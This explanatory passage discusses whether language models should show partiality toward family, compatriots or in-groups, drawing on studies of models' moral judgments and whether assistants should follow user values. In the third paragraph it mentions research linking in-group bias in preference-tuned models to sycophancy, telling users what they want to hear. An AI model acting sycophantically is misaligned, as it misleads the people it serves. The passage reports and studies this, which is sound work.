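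Sauter and Schirmer found that models whose answers matched people's in the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to changes in context as people did. OpenHermes 2.5, for example, agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original scenarios, but its responses to emotional details followed people's more closely than those of several models with higher agreement. A model trained only to match people's answers to fixed questions might still react to family ties very differently from people.

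The remaining option is for the model to follow its user's values. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to apply rules regardless of context, while a personal assistant might need to reflect a particular set of values. Following the user's values allows for reasonable disagreement about what people owe to relatives, compatriots and strangers. If a donor wants to support children in her own town, it is hard to see why an assistant should overrule her, since the money is hers.

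A user's values can harm other people, however. A manager who prefers applicants from his own background has no right to a hiring assistant that shares the preference. Training a model to please users can also introduce partiality that nobody chose. Hu and colleagues suggest in a preprint that the in-group bias remaining in preference-tuned models may be linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

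Much of the disagreement depends on whose resources the model is allocating and who loses out. Someone who defends partiality towards family can still insist that a judge or a hospital treat strangers equally, and someone who favours impartiality can accept that an assistant should help a parent do what is best for their own child. Institutions with a duty to a particular group are harder cases. A government's assistant may have good reason to put citizens first when it allocates housing, but it is much less clear whether it should do so when advising on how to divide scarce vaccines between countries in a pandemic.
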